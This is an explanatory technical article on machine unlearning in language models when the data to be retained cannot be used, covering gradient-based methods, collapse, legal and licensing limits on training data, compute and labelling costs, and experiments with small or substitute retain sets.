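# Machine unlearning when the data to be retained cannot be used

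## What unlearning does and why it usually needs retain data

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model already trained on it. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask for the deletion of their personal data. Rights holders object to models that can recite their books, developers discover poisoned or unlawfully collected examples after training, and some people want to remove knowledge about making biological weapons from language models. Deleting a file from a disk doesn't solve these problems, because the file's influence remains in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

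Training a new model without the unwanted data would remove its influence. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and calls full retraining generally infeasible at the scale of these models. It adds that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. Most methods therefore briefly train the existing model further. This tends to damage knowledge and abilities that the model was meant to keep, and the usual protection is to train at the same time on examples that it should continue to handle well. A practitioner may not have such examples, perhaps because they lack permission to use them or because obtaining and processing them costs too much.

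### Forget set, retain set, retrained model

An unlearning problem starts with a trained model and a forget set, the examples whose influence or content must be removed. The retain set contains the examples used to preserve the model's other behaviour during unlearning. Formally, it is everything in the training set outside the forget set. Running the original training procedure from scratch on the retain set produces the retrained model, the usual standard of comparison.

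*Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) defines exact unlearning for a classifier as obtaining the parameters that training without the forget set would have found. Approximate unlearning uses little computation to change the existing parameters, aiming to get close to that retrained model. Exact unlearning doesn't always require retraining from scratch. A training scheme called SISA splits the data into parts and saves checkpoints (copies of the model at intermediate stages), so that after a deletion, training restarts from a checkpoint that was not trained on the deleted example. But the owner has to set this up before training, as Qiu and colleagues point out, and the restart still needs the remaining data.

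When asked about a person whose records it never saw, the retrained model will typically give a fluent but wrong guess. It does not produce gibberish or answer "I don't know" to every question. A method can therefore miss the standard by forgetting too much as well as too little.

Much of the evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark designed to make comparison with a retrained model practical. It contains 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all 200, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can produce the retrained model by fine-tuning the base model again without the chosen authors. This takes little compute, whereas retraining on a full-sized pretraining corpus is impractical.

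### The two-part objective

Most approximate methods minimise a sum of two terms:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

λ sets the weight of protection relative to removal. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) both state the problem in this form, and much of the literature consists of different choices for the two terms.

The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent. A language model's prediction loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text, and ordinary training lowers that loss. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the loss on the forget set, so each step raises it. This is meant to roughly reverse what training did. Adding the ordinary training loss on a retain set gives a method called gradient difference. *GRU* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) gives λ = 1 as the typical setting.

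The retain loss is usually one of two kinds. The first is the ordinary training loss, which is lower when the model predicts the retain examples correctly. The second is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It penalises differences between the current model's next-word probabilities and those of the original model on each retain prompt.

The ordinary loss needs correct text as a target, and it keeps training the model on that text, so the model can drift towards the style and subject of the retain set. The KL term needs only prompts and trains the model to match the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes, but it requires keeping the original model or its saved outputs. Before the first step, the model being trained is identical to the original, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The KL term therefore has no effect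 on that step and begins to constrain the model only once the model has changed.

Raising λ, the weight on the retain loss, can improve both forgetting and utility, meaning performance on everything the model was not asked to forget. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a gentler variant of gradient ascent to remove 10% of the TOFU authors, and varied the weight from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout. Forget quality, which they measure as the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one, rose up to a weight of about 2 and then fell. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence structure and answer templates while the forget loss disturbs the particular facts, so the unlearned model gives fluent wrong answers like those of the retrained model. If they are right, a practitioner without retain data loses some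 forget quality as well as utility.

### Three things that go by the name of retain data

The formal retain set is all the training data left after the deletion, and it protects exactly what the retrained model would have learned. In practice, methods rarely use all of it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* that storage, privacy and access constraints often make the complete set unavailable. A method that trained on all of it would also lose its computational advantage over retraining. Those who do have the data use a small sample of it.

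Neighbour data consists of examples close to the forget set in topic or form that the model should still handle correctly. It helps keep the deletion from spreading to related knowledge. When the target is one politician, the neighbours might be her colleagues and rivals. For each person to forget, *Opt-Out* (2024) chooses ten other people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it. Twenty targets gave 144 distinct neighbours. The reason for using neighbours is that general text may not teach a model to separate an entity from the knowledge around it.

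General-domain data is broad text or images unrelated to the forget set, and it protects fluency and common knowledge. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is a frequent choice for language models. It is easy to get, but it can leave knowledge close to the forget set unprotected. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed biosecurity knowledge from a Mistral 7B model using WikiText as the retain set and RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. Overall accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 59.6% to 56.9%. The overall score obscured most of the harm, as college biology fell from 72.9% to 60.4% and college medicine from 57.8% to 44.3%. Such harm is not inevitable, since college biology lost less than two points when the same method and data were used on a Llama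 3 model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues combine the two, replacing the missing training data with neighbours (other invented authors for TOFU, harmless academic texts for hazardous biology) and general text such as WikiText. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) finds that relying on any single neighbour set is suboptimal and that more diverse neighbours improve the balance between forgetting and retention. Even a good mixture is only a sample of what the model must retain, which *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes as every fact disjoint from the forget target. Nobody can list all of those facts.

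### Why forgetting spills over

A model uses the same parameters for many examples, so changing them to raise the loss on one set generally changes the loss on others too.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. One gradient ascent step of size η moves the parameters by η times the forget gradient. To a first approximation, the loss on any other set then changes by η times the dot product of the two gradients:

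change in retain loss ≈ η × (forget gradient · retain gradient)

For a model with two parameters, a forget gradient of (3, 4), a retain gradient of (4, 3) and η = 0.01, the step raises the loss on the forget set by 0.01 × (3×3 + 4×4) = 0.25 and the loss on the retain set by 0.01 × (3×4 + 4×3) = 0.24. The two increases are almost equal because the gradients point in nearly the same direction. If the retain gradient were (4, −3), the dot product would be zero and the loss on the retain set would not change, to this order of approximation.

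Now add the ordinary retain loss with weight λ. The parameters move by η times (forget gradient − λ × retain gradient), and the same arithmetic gives:

| λ | Change in loss on the forget set | Change in loss on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.115 |
| 0.96 | +0.0196 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

At λ = 0.96 the retain set is protected, but the step achieves less than a tenth of the forgetting it did before, because the gradients overlap so much. *GRU* reaches the result in that row directly by removing from each forgetting step the component that would raise the retain loss. Every row except the top one requires the retain gradient, which must be computed from retain data or estimated from something else.

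Papers use different sign conventions for this dot product. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) calls a version of it the G-effect and uses the gradient of the unlearning objective. Because the method minimises that objective, the update moves against the gradient, and a negative value signals harm. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use the sign convention of the example above. They also warn that the rule is a first-order diagnostic for a single step. It can predict which sets will be harmed and in what order, but not the final result of a long run.

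They measured one such run on a model trained on TOFU authors, applying gradient ascent to five facts about each of 20 authors. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 on those facts and from 0.995 to 0.658 on questions about authors outside the request. For other facts about the same 20 authors, which the model knew but the request left out, it fell to 0.624, only slightly lower than for authors outside the request. So most of what looked like forgetting a person was general decay in the model. When the request also included facts the model had never learned, the average for authors outside the request fell to 0.412.

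Part of the overlap is in the forget examples themselves. A sentence giving someone's birthplace contains one private fact and a lot of ordinary English, and gradient ascent on the whole sentence makes all of it less probable. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting damage as compromised linguistic structure or too many refusals.

### Catastrophic collapse

When gradient ascent runs alone for long enough, spillover grows into what Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Utility drops quickly to zero, the outputs become gibberish, and forget quality improves briefly before it also falls.

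This happens because the loss has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of an answer from 100% to 1% adds about 4.6 to the loss. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% adds another 4.6, even though the model had already forgotten the answer for most purposes. In a simple classifier, the gradient for the correct label is proportional to (1 − p), where p is the probability of that label, so it shrinks as ordinary training raises p towards 1. Gradient ascent instead lowers p towards 0, so an example that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the parameters at nearly full strength. For logistic regression, under some conditions on the data, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of gradient ascent steps, but only logarithmically with their own bounded loss, negative preference optimization.

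When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors in TOFU, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. One could stop before the decline, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop. In the *GRU* experiments, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent without retain data for five epochs (passes through the forget set) on two models, removing either 5% or 10% of the authors. Model utility, initially 0.52 for one model and 0.63 for the other, fell to 0.00 in all four cases. Forget quality was still far from that of the retrained models.

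Not every run ends like that. Hu and colleagues report results on several benchmarks for gradient ascent at a favourable point in its training run. On MUSE-Books, which tests the removal of books, the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 0.669 to 0.196. On Hubble-YAGO, a benchmark of facts about entities, verbatim recall of the forget set fell from 1.000 to 0.394 while MMLU accuracy stayed at about 50%. The Hubble-YAGO result shows that forgetting without retain data need not destroy general knowledge, though MMLU would not detect damage to neighbouring facts.

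A retain loss helps but does not prevent the divergence. Zhang and colleagues saw gradient ascent with a retain loss rise and collapse in much the same way when removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. The forget term has no lower bound and tends to dominate the sum. Unlearning without retain data therefore has two separate problems. The forget loss can diverge, and nothing measures or offsets each step's effect on the rest of the model.

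### Retain-free and forget-only unlearning

The literature's names for working without retain data are loose, and two settings need to stay apart.

Retain-free unlearning uses no real retain data at the time of the request. It may use generated data, such as text that another model wrote, or a summary of the training data that the owner saved earlier, such as averages of the model's internal features. A method that uses WikiText relies on surrogate data, which is real data from another source, so it is not retain-free by this definition, even if its user has none of the original training data. Surrogate data also raises its own questions of permission and cost.

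Forget-only unlearning is stricter because its only inputs are the trained model and the forget set. This rules out the retained data, training logs, checkpoints, gradients and any auxiliary statistics not already stored in the model (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026, *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*). Plain gradient ascent is forget-only. Hu and colleagues call their setting "retain-set-free", but their method is also forget-only, since it uses only the forget set and the model's own predictions on it. The "retain-data-free" experiments in *GRU* are forget-only as well. The "data-blind" setting of Kim and colleagues is harder in one respect, because the user has no ready-made forget set and must first find out what the model knows.

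## Finding out which data may be used and what they would cost

Before choosing a method, a practitioner can find out who holds the training data, whether copies still exist, whether the holder may use the data for unlearning, and what it would cost to prepare them. These facts determine whether unlearning has to be retain-free, forget-only or neither. People often confuse them. "We can't use the training data" may mean that a contract forbids it, that somebody deleted the files, or that nobody has had time to clean them, and each case has a different remedy.

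### Who holds the data

The search for usable data begins with the model's training history, because most models in use have gone through at least two rounds of training, often at different companies. Suppose a hospital downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on its own letters, and a patient then asks for deletion. The other patients' letters can serve as retain data for what the model learned in fine-tuning, but they do not cover the general abilities it gained in pretraining. To protect those abilities, the hospital would need general-domain data from elsewhere, because it never had the pretraining corpus. A customer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface cannot change its parameters, so the provider has to work out which data are available.

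It helps to keep a separate record for each copy of a dataset: where the copy came from, which licence covers it, when that licence expires, why it was collected, and whether a court or regulator has restricted it. A list of titles is not detailed enough, as a recent copyright settlement shows.

### Data that the holder must destroy

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. Business Standard's *How Anthropic ended up paying $1.5 bn for training Claude* reports that the company built its library by buying and scanning millions of printed books and by downloading more than seven million files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was infringement.

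The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from the pirate libraries, along with any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, and to certify in writing that it has done so. Anthropic may keep the scanned copies and anything made from those, so it could have to destroy one file of a novel while keeping another file of the same novel. The release covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and is expressly not a licence to train on the works.

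Any existing legal duty to preserve the files overrides the duty to destroy them, which matters while other claims remain open. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California counted 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, whose owners can still sue. An inventory would find files preserved for such claims, but the duty to keep them as evidence does not give permission to train on them.

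One objector asked for the deletion of AI models as well. The court overruled the objection because the request went beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic had stated that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, those models have nothing to unlearn from these files. It would be wrong to cite the case as an example of unlearning, because it concerns the destruction of data.

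If such files had been in a training corpus, destroying them would have left the model unchanged while removing the forget set and part of the possible retain data. Any unlearning run that needs the files, and any later test of whether their content can still be recovered, must therefore be done before the destruction deadline or use something saved beforehand. Whether a saved summary would itself count as a "copy" is a question for lawyers, since none of the agreement's 37 definitions covers that word.

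### Expired licences and data protection law

Licences often run for a fixed term, and *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists expired authorisation among the reasons why training data become inaccessible. In 2023, according to the British newspaper *i*, Twitter told academics whose bulk-access contracts were ending to delete the tweets they had collected unless they bought a much more expensive plan. A practitioner should check whether a data contract requires deleting the files when the term ends or only stopping their use. They should also check whether the permitted uses include maintaining a model already trained on the data, because a licence "to train" one named model may not cover repeated unlearning runs years later.

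Personal data raise a different set of limits. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation contains three that bear directly on a retain set:

- Purpose limitation: an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: it may process only what the purpose requires.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

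Using some of the original training records to keep the same model working is arguably close to the purpose for which the organisation trained it. Using customer-service logs that were never training data as surrogate data is a new purpose and needs its own justification. An organisation that complies with storage limitation by deleting training records soon after training will have no retain set when the first deletion request arrives. If it instead keeps everything in case of future requests, it has to explain why that is necessary.

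The right to deletion in Article 17 applies only on certain grounds, including withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, and data that are no longer necessary. Exceptions include legal claims and some research. The organisation must act without undue delay, and Article 12 normally gives it one month to report what it has done, with up to two more for complex cases. If the person who requested deletion also appears in a file of retain examples, the organisation can't go on training with that file as it stands.

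A company can be barred from using data that is publicly available. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train the company's Grok model. X agreed to stop processing the posts it had collected for that purpose between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The posts could still be read on the site.

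### Withdrawn datasets

Sometimes the publisher of a dataset withdraws it. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion web addresses of images, with captions, that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the dataset was temporarily removed after the discovery that it contained links to child sexual abuse images. Stanford researchers had reported this in December 2023. The dataset's publisher, LAION, reissued it as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

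For a model trained on the original dataset, the reissue is close to ideal retain data because only a tiny fraction of it differs. But the dataset contains links to images, not the images themselves, so any image that has disappeared from the web since the model was trained can no longer be downloaded. Old copies of the first version, which may be on many disks, also still contain the links that LAION removed, so the record of each copy has to include its version.

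An inventory of usable data has to cover the data to be forgotten as well as the data to be retained, because the person who asks for a removal may be unable or unwilling to hand over the material. Some images are illegal to possess in most countries, so a developer generally cannot collect them and run gradient ascent on them.

### Models with undisclosed training data

Many users of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download) can't work out which training data they may use, because the developer never said what the data were. Shamsian and colleagues give the example of Whisper large-V3, a speech recognition model trained on a proprietary collection of more than 5 million hours of audio. Its users can't obtain any of that audio, but they can use a public collection of recorded speech, such as LibriSpeech, as surrogate data.

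Training data is among the subjects on which large AI developers disclose least, according to the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the questions and the addition of new companies, so the current score is more informative than the drop.

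Since August 2025, EU law has required any company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's template, companies list the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. That is enough to choose a sensible surrogate. If the summary lists Wikipedia and a particular set of news sites, text from those sources is a better stand-in than text from elsewhere. But the summary doesn't identify individual documents, so it can't be used to determine whether a given person's page was in the corpus. Litigation sometimes reveals more. According to Business Standard, the scanning project at Anthropic became known through unsealed court documents.

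A few developers publish their training corpora, code and intermediate checkpoints along with their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, does this for its OLMo language models. A practitioner working on OLMo can search the corpus for the content to be removed, count how often it occurs, and draw retain examples from text the model is known to have been trained on. When a corpus is undisclosed, practitioners have to guess at all three. Even with a published corpus, they may need permission to use the text. The institute's licence for Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, covers the collection as a database, but the rights in each web page remain with whoever wrote it. A published corpus can also be expensive to use, and the expense can be calculated.

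### What the computation costs

Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through a language model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients on the way back takes about four more. This gives a standard rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the model over the text without training takes 2 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations. This rule leaves out some of the computation for long documents, but it is good enough for choosing a method.

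A forget set of 1 million tokens is realistic. *GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MUSE benchmark has 0.8 million forget tokens and 1.6 million retain tokens for news articles, and 1.1 million and 0.5 million for the Harry Potter books and a fan wiki about them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one pass of gradient ascent over 1 million forget tokens needs 6 × 8 billion × 1 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training on an equal amount of retain data doubles this. A KL term adds a forward pass by the original model over the retain data, which takes another 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations and brings the total to 1.12 × 10¹⁷.

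To turn operations into time, assume a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the advertised peak of an Nvidia H100. (Training all the parameters of a model this size takes more memory than one such chip has, so in practice several would share the work.)

| Job for an 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 1 million forget tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes |
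| The same with equal retain data and a reference pass | 1.12 × 10¹⁷ | under 5 minutes |
| Five such passes, repeated for 20 settings of the method | 1.12 × 10¹⁹ | about 8 hours |
| Reading a trillion-token corpus once | 1.6 × 10²² | about 460 days |
| Training on a trillion-token corpus once | 4.8 × 10²² | about 3.8 years |

Including the retain data more than doubles the processor time for a pass, but the total is still under five minutes. Retraining on a trillion tokens takes over 400,000 times as long, or some 33,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $80,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. Modern models are trained on far more tokens than that. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, which would bring the cost above a million dollars. A large company could pay that once, but not for every deletion request.

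Methods that have to process the whole corpus when an unlearning request arrives take too much compute. These include full retraining and computing an average gradient or other statistics over all the retained data. Collecting such statistics during the original training takes much less additional compute, because the model is already processing the text. The compute needed for a retain loss is acceptable if the sample is about as large as the forget set.

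Storage can be a tighter limit than computation. Shamsian and colleagues start from the idea of moving the model only in directions that leave the loss on every retain example unchanged. Doing this exactly requires a separate gradient for each example in the retain set, which they call very demanding, so they use a small batch at each step instead. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one full gradient at two bytes per number takes 16 gigabytes, so the gradients of 3,800 examples would fill about 61 terabytes. Saving the original model's predictions to skip the reference pass is also not worthwhile, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, full predictions for 1 million positions take 256 gigabytes and save 40 seconds of computing per pass.

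Measured times agree with the estimate that using retain data adds little machine time. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) reports times for several methods on RETURN, a benchmark of questions about real people, with three people removed at each stage. Gradient ascent took 195.6 seconds a stage, and gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, took 229.5, or 17% more. A method that trains the model to refuse questions about the forget set, also with a retain loss, took 178.8 seconds, less than gradient ascent alone. The method of Gao and colleagues uses no retained data but took 327.6 seconds because it trains extra components, so going without retain data does not reliably save machine time. All these figures exclude the search for good settings, which takes many runs for most methods.

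### What the data themselves cost

The formula leaves out most of the expense, which comes from collecting the examples, cleaning them, labelling them if the method needs correct answers, and screening them for content that the model is supposed to forget.

Bae and colleagues list the sizes of the retain sets that the other methods in their comparison needed:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Retain examples |
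|---|---|---|
| RETURN | facts about real people | 150 |
| TruthfulQA | false answers to misleading questions | 817 |
| ScienceQA | school science topics | 1,827 |
| TOFU | invented authors | 3,800 |
| Total | | 6,594 |

They argue that collecting enough good retain data can take a very long time, which delays unlearning once a model is deployed and leaves sensitive information exposed in the meantime. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure the delay. Benchmarks avoid this work because they supply the retain set. TOFU's, for example, contains 3,800 examples, or 95% of its question-answer pairs.

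If a person needs three minutes to write and check one question with its answer, 150 examples take roughly a working day and 3,800 take 190 hours, or about five weeks for one employee. The computation for the same examples takes minutes. The KL form of the retain loss needs only prompts, so anyone who finds labelling too expensive has a reason to try it before giving up on retain data.

The cost of collecting data varies enormously. If the licence permits, a script can download half a million tokens from a fan wiki, as in MUSE, in an afternoon, which is about as much text as four novels. Business Standard reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying used books, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages to build a training corpus of millions of books. No retain set needs to be so large, but lawfully acquiring text that is otherwise unavailable can involve this kind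 of purchasing and scanning.

Screening the retain data for content the model should forget is easy to overlook. If a retain example contains a fact to be forgotten, the retain loss teaches it back while the forget loss removes it. Searching for exact names and phrases finds the obvious cases but misses paraphrases. A common remedy is an embedding model, a small network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. Bae and colleagues used one to decide whether users' questions concerned the forget set. Off the shelf, it caught 94% of the questions that did, but 22% of the questions it flagged were unrelated to it. After they trained the model on pairs of deceptively similar questions, 10% of the flagged questions were unrelated, and it still caught 93% of the relevant ones. A retain set may be easier or harder to screen than users' questions.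 At similar error rates, a screened set would still contain some forget content, and a person would have to look at the flagged examples.

It is also unsafe to discard everything that resembles the forget set, because the most useful neighbour data resemble it too. A page about the target's colleague belongs in the retain set even if it mentions the target once, but someone then has to edit the page. This work is slow and takes skill, and there is more of it as the retain set grows.

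An owner can avoid much of the delay by collecting, cleaning and licensing a pool of retain examples before any request arrives, which leaves only the screening for afterwards. The screening has to be repeated for each request, since an example that was safe to train on last month may be covered by this month's deletion request. In the ScienceQA experiment, for example, each stage moves one more science topic from the retain set to the forget set.

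Expense is therefore seldom a good reason to work from the forget set alone when a few hundred suitable prompts are available and the law allows their use. It is a good reason not to retrain, and sometimes to prefer unlabelled prompts or a public substitute. Missing permission is harder to overcome, because money cannot solve the problem unless the rights holder consents.

### Five cases of access

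How much retain data is enough depends partly on how varied the retained knowledge is. Niu and colleagues reduce the weight of forget examples whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the average retain gradient, and they tested how much retain data the weighting needs. They measured the performance lost on the retain set as a percentage of the performance lost on the forget set, so lower is better. On TOFU, with 10% of the fictitious authors to forget, the result was 31.7% for negative preference optimization alone, 14.3% with weights computed from the full retain set, and 17.8% with weights computed from a fifth of it. A fifth of the retain set was therefore enough to keep most of the benefit. But TOFU's fictitious authors are much alike, so a fifth of them represents the rest better than a small sample could represent a web-scale corpus.

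The inventory should place a job in one of the following rows. A model trained in two rounds may need two rows, such as full access to the fine-tuning data and surrogate data for the earlier round. Generated examples are also an option in any row where the practitioner can run the model.

| Access | Typical situation | What it makes possible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retain set | The owner kept its own fine-tuning data; a model with an open corpus, such as OLMo | Retraining if the set is small; otherwise a free choice of retain examples and neighbours | Computation on a large corpus; screening |
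| Small sample | Part of the data survived a deletion, or a licence covers only part | A retain loss; the projection of Shamsian and colleagues; the weighting of Niu and colleagues | Topics missing from the sample have no direct protection |
| Surrogate data only | An open-weight model with an undisclosed corpus, such as Whisper | The same methods, preferably with a KL term | Differences between the surrogate and the real training data; the surrogate's own licence |
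| Saved summary only | The owner stored statistics before it deleted the records | Methods designed for that kind of summary | Nobody can extend the summary later; legal limits may apply to it as well |
| Forget set only | Neither data nor summary survives, or no use of them is lawful | Forget-only methods | No independent examples to show what else the model is losing |

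## Using a small or substitute retain set

Developers may have only a few hundred usable training examples, or none but plenty of public text. A retain loss can still work in both cases, though published results seem to conflict on how well. In one experiment, protection broke down when 250 examples were left. In another, 25 Wikipedia passages, used repeatedly, did about as well as 500.

### Shrinking and replacing a retain set

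Gao and colleagues ran the more discouraging experiment, which they use to argue for a method that needs no retain data. They used several existing methods to remove biology, physics, chemistry and economics, one after another, from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on ScienceQA. The removed topics contained 2,427 questions in all. The remaining science questions, about 5,000 at the start, formed the retain set. They then repeated the run with progressively smaller random samples of that set, down to a single question, and measured accuracy on unseen questions from the topics the model should have kept.

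With 1,000 retain questions, two methods began to lose accuracy: EUL, which trains small extra layers, and SOGD, a version of gradient difference with a more elaborate optimiser. With 250 questions, every method had lost a great deal of accuracy.

In a second test, the retain set stayed the same size, but questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, replaced 20% to 100% of the science questions. Accuracy on the retained science topics dropped sharply for all methods at 90% replacement, which left 500 science questions and 4,500 common-sense ones. When the retain set contained only science questions, accuracy dropped sharply for all methods at 250 questions. The common-sense questions therefore seem not to have helped protect science knowledge, and they may have done slight harm.

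Replacing up to 80% of the science questions caused no such fall, so the retain set could contain 1,000 science questions and 4,000 about something else. Including other questions is useful because a retain set made up only of neighbours leaves other abilities unprotected. When the methods used science questions as retain data, two of the gentler ones had lost 20% of their accuracy on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA, another question-answering test, by the fourth deletion, although the model had not been asked to forget anything in either. EUL and SOGD dropped sharply on both tests after the first deletion.

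### Why 25 passages could be enough

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *RA²*. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using WikiText as the retain set. Their method works on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. At one layer, it pulls the states of hazardous text towards nearby states from a stored set of 5,000 produced by ordinary text. At the next layer, it penalises any change in the states of ordinary text compared with the original model. This penalty is the retain loss. Without it, accuracy on MMLU fell to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

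Ling and colleagues tested how much text the method needs by cutting the retain set from 500 passages to 25. They kept the total number of presentations the same, so each remaining passage appeared more often. They also placed a hazardous question before MMLU questions to see whether the model could still answer the harmless ones.

| Distinct passages | MMLU (%) | MMLU after a hazardous question (%) |
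|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56 | 41.77 |
| 250 | 52.85 | 44.19 |
| 100 | 55.90 | 52.04 |
| 50 | 54.90 | 50.11 |
| 25 | 56.03 | 51.82 |

The worst MMLU score came with 250 passages, so the scores evidently move by a few points for reasons unrelated to the number of passages. The half-point gap between 500 and 25 passages is therefore meaningless. None of the MMLU results resemble the breakdown on ScienceQA.

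The most likely explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Gao and colleagues removed some parts of school science and tested others, so they measured neighbour knowledge. MMLU averages over dozens of subjects, most of them far from biological weapons or hacking, and the WikiText test by Zhu and colleagues showed that this average can hide a large loss in college biology. The 25 passages may therefore have protected general ability but not knowledge of biology.

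The right-hand column is weak evidence against this. Accuracy near hazardous content rose as the retain set shrank, but the column measures accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions in an unusual context, not whether the model still knows harmless biology. The rise may also mean that the model forgot less, which the volume test can't rule out because it has no forgetting score. When Ling and colleagues weakened the forgetting part of their method until the model still answered 62.7% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, accuracy near hazardous content also rose, to 54.4%.

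The two experiments also use different kinds of examples. A WikiText passage contains many tokens, and RA² is designed to preserve the model's internal state at each one. A ScienceQA example trains the model only on a short answer, such as "The answer is A". Twenty-five passages therefore impose far more constraints than 25 multiple-choice questions. The Llama model also went through four deletions, while Zephyr went through one.

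### What else decides the amount

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues complicates the distinction between neighbour knowledge and general ability. On TOFU, they made a model unlearn three groups of invented authors one after another, with other invented authors as the retain set, and then repeated the run with 10% and 1% of the retain data. The table gives accuracy after the last deletion for SOPO, which trains the model to refuse questions about the forget set, and SOGD, which raises the loss on those questions.

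| Method and retain data | Authors to forget | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| SOPO, full retain set | 34.5 | 80.2 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| SOPO, 10% | 30.4 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| SOPO, 1% | 34.2 | 67.5 | 71.4 | 68.0 |
| SOGD, full retain set | 17.4 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SOGD, 10% | 18.0 | 40.7 | 35.5 | 40.1 |

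With SOPO, cutting the retain set to 10% lowered accuracy on world facts by more than five points but barely affected knowledge of the other invented authors in TOFU. The opposite would be expected if general ability needed little data and neighbour knowledge needed a lot. TOFU's authors are alike, which probably protected knowledge of them, while world facts were never in the retain set and had only incidental protection. At 1%, which is at most 40 examples, all scores fell together.

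The choice of forget loss matters at least as much as the amount of retain data. A tenth of the retain set was nearly enough for SOPO, but with the same amount SOGD lost about half its accuracy on everything it was supposed to keep. An unbounded forget loss has to be counteracted constantly, and a small retain set can't do that.

On CLINC150, a test in which the model sorts customers' requests by purpose, SOPO with only 1% of the retain set kept accuracy on the retained categories at 97.3%, compared with 99.6% with the full set. Scores on two unrelated language tasks each fell by less than two points. But the model still recognised more than half of the requests it was supposed to forget, so the retain set had less damage to prevent.

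Nearness also depends on how a question is phrased. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, cite Chang and Lee's *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025), which found that unlearning a person or other entity particularly harms syntactic neighbours, questions built like the ones in the forget set. Someone removing "Where was X born?" should therefore include birthplace questions about unrelated people in the retain set, which are easy to write. But form alone isn't enough. Gao and colleagues had put CommonsenseQA into the same question-and-answer format as ScienceQA, and it still failed to protect the model's knowledge of science.

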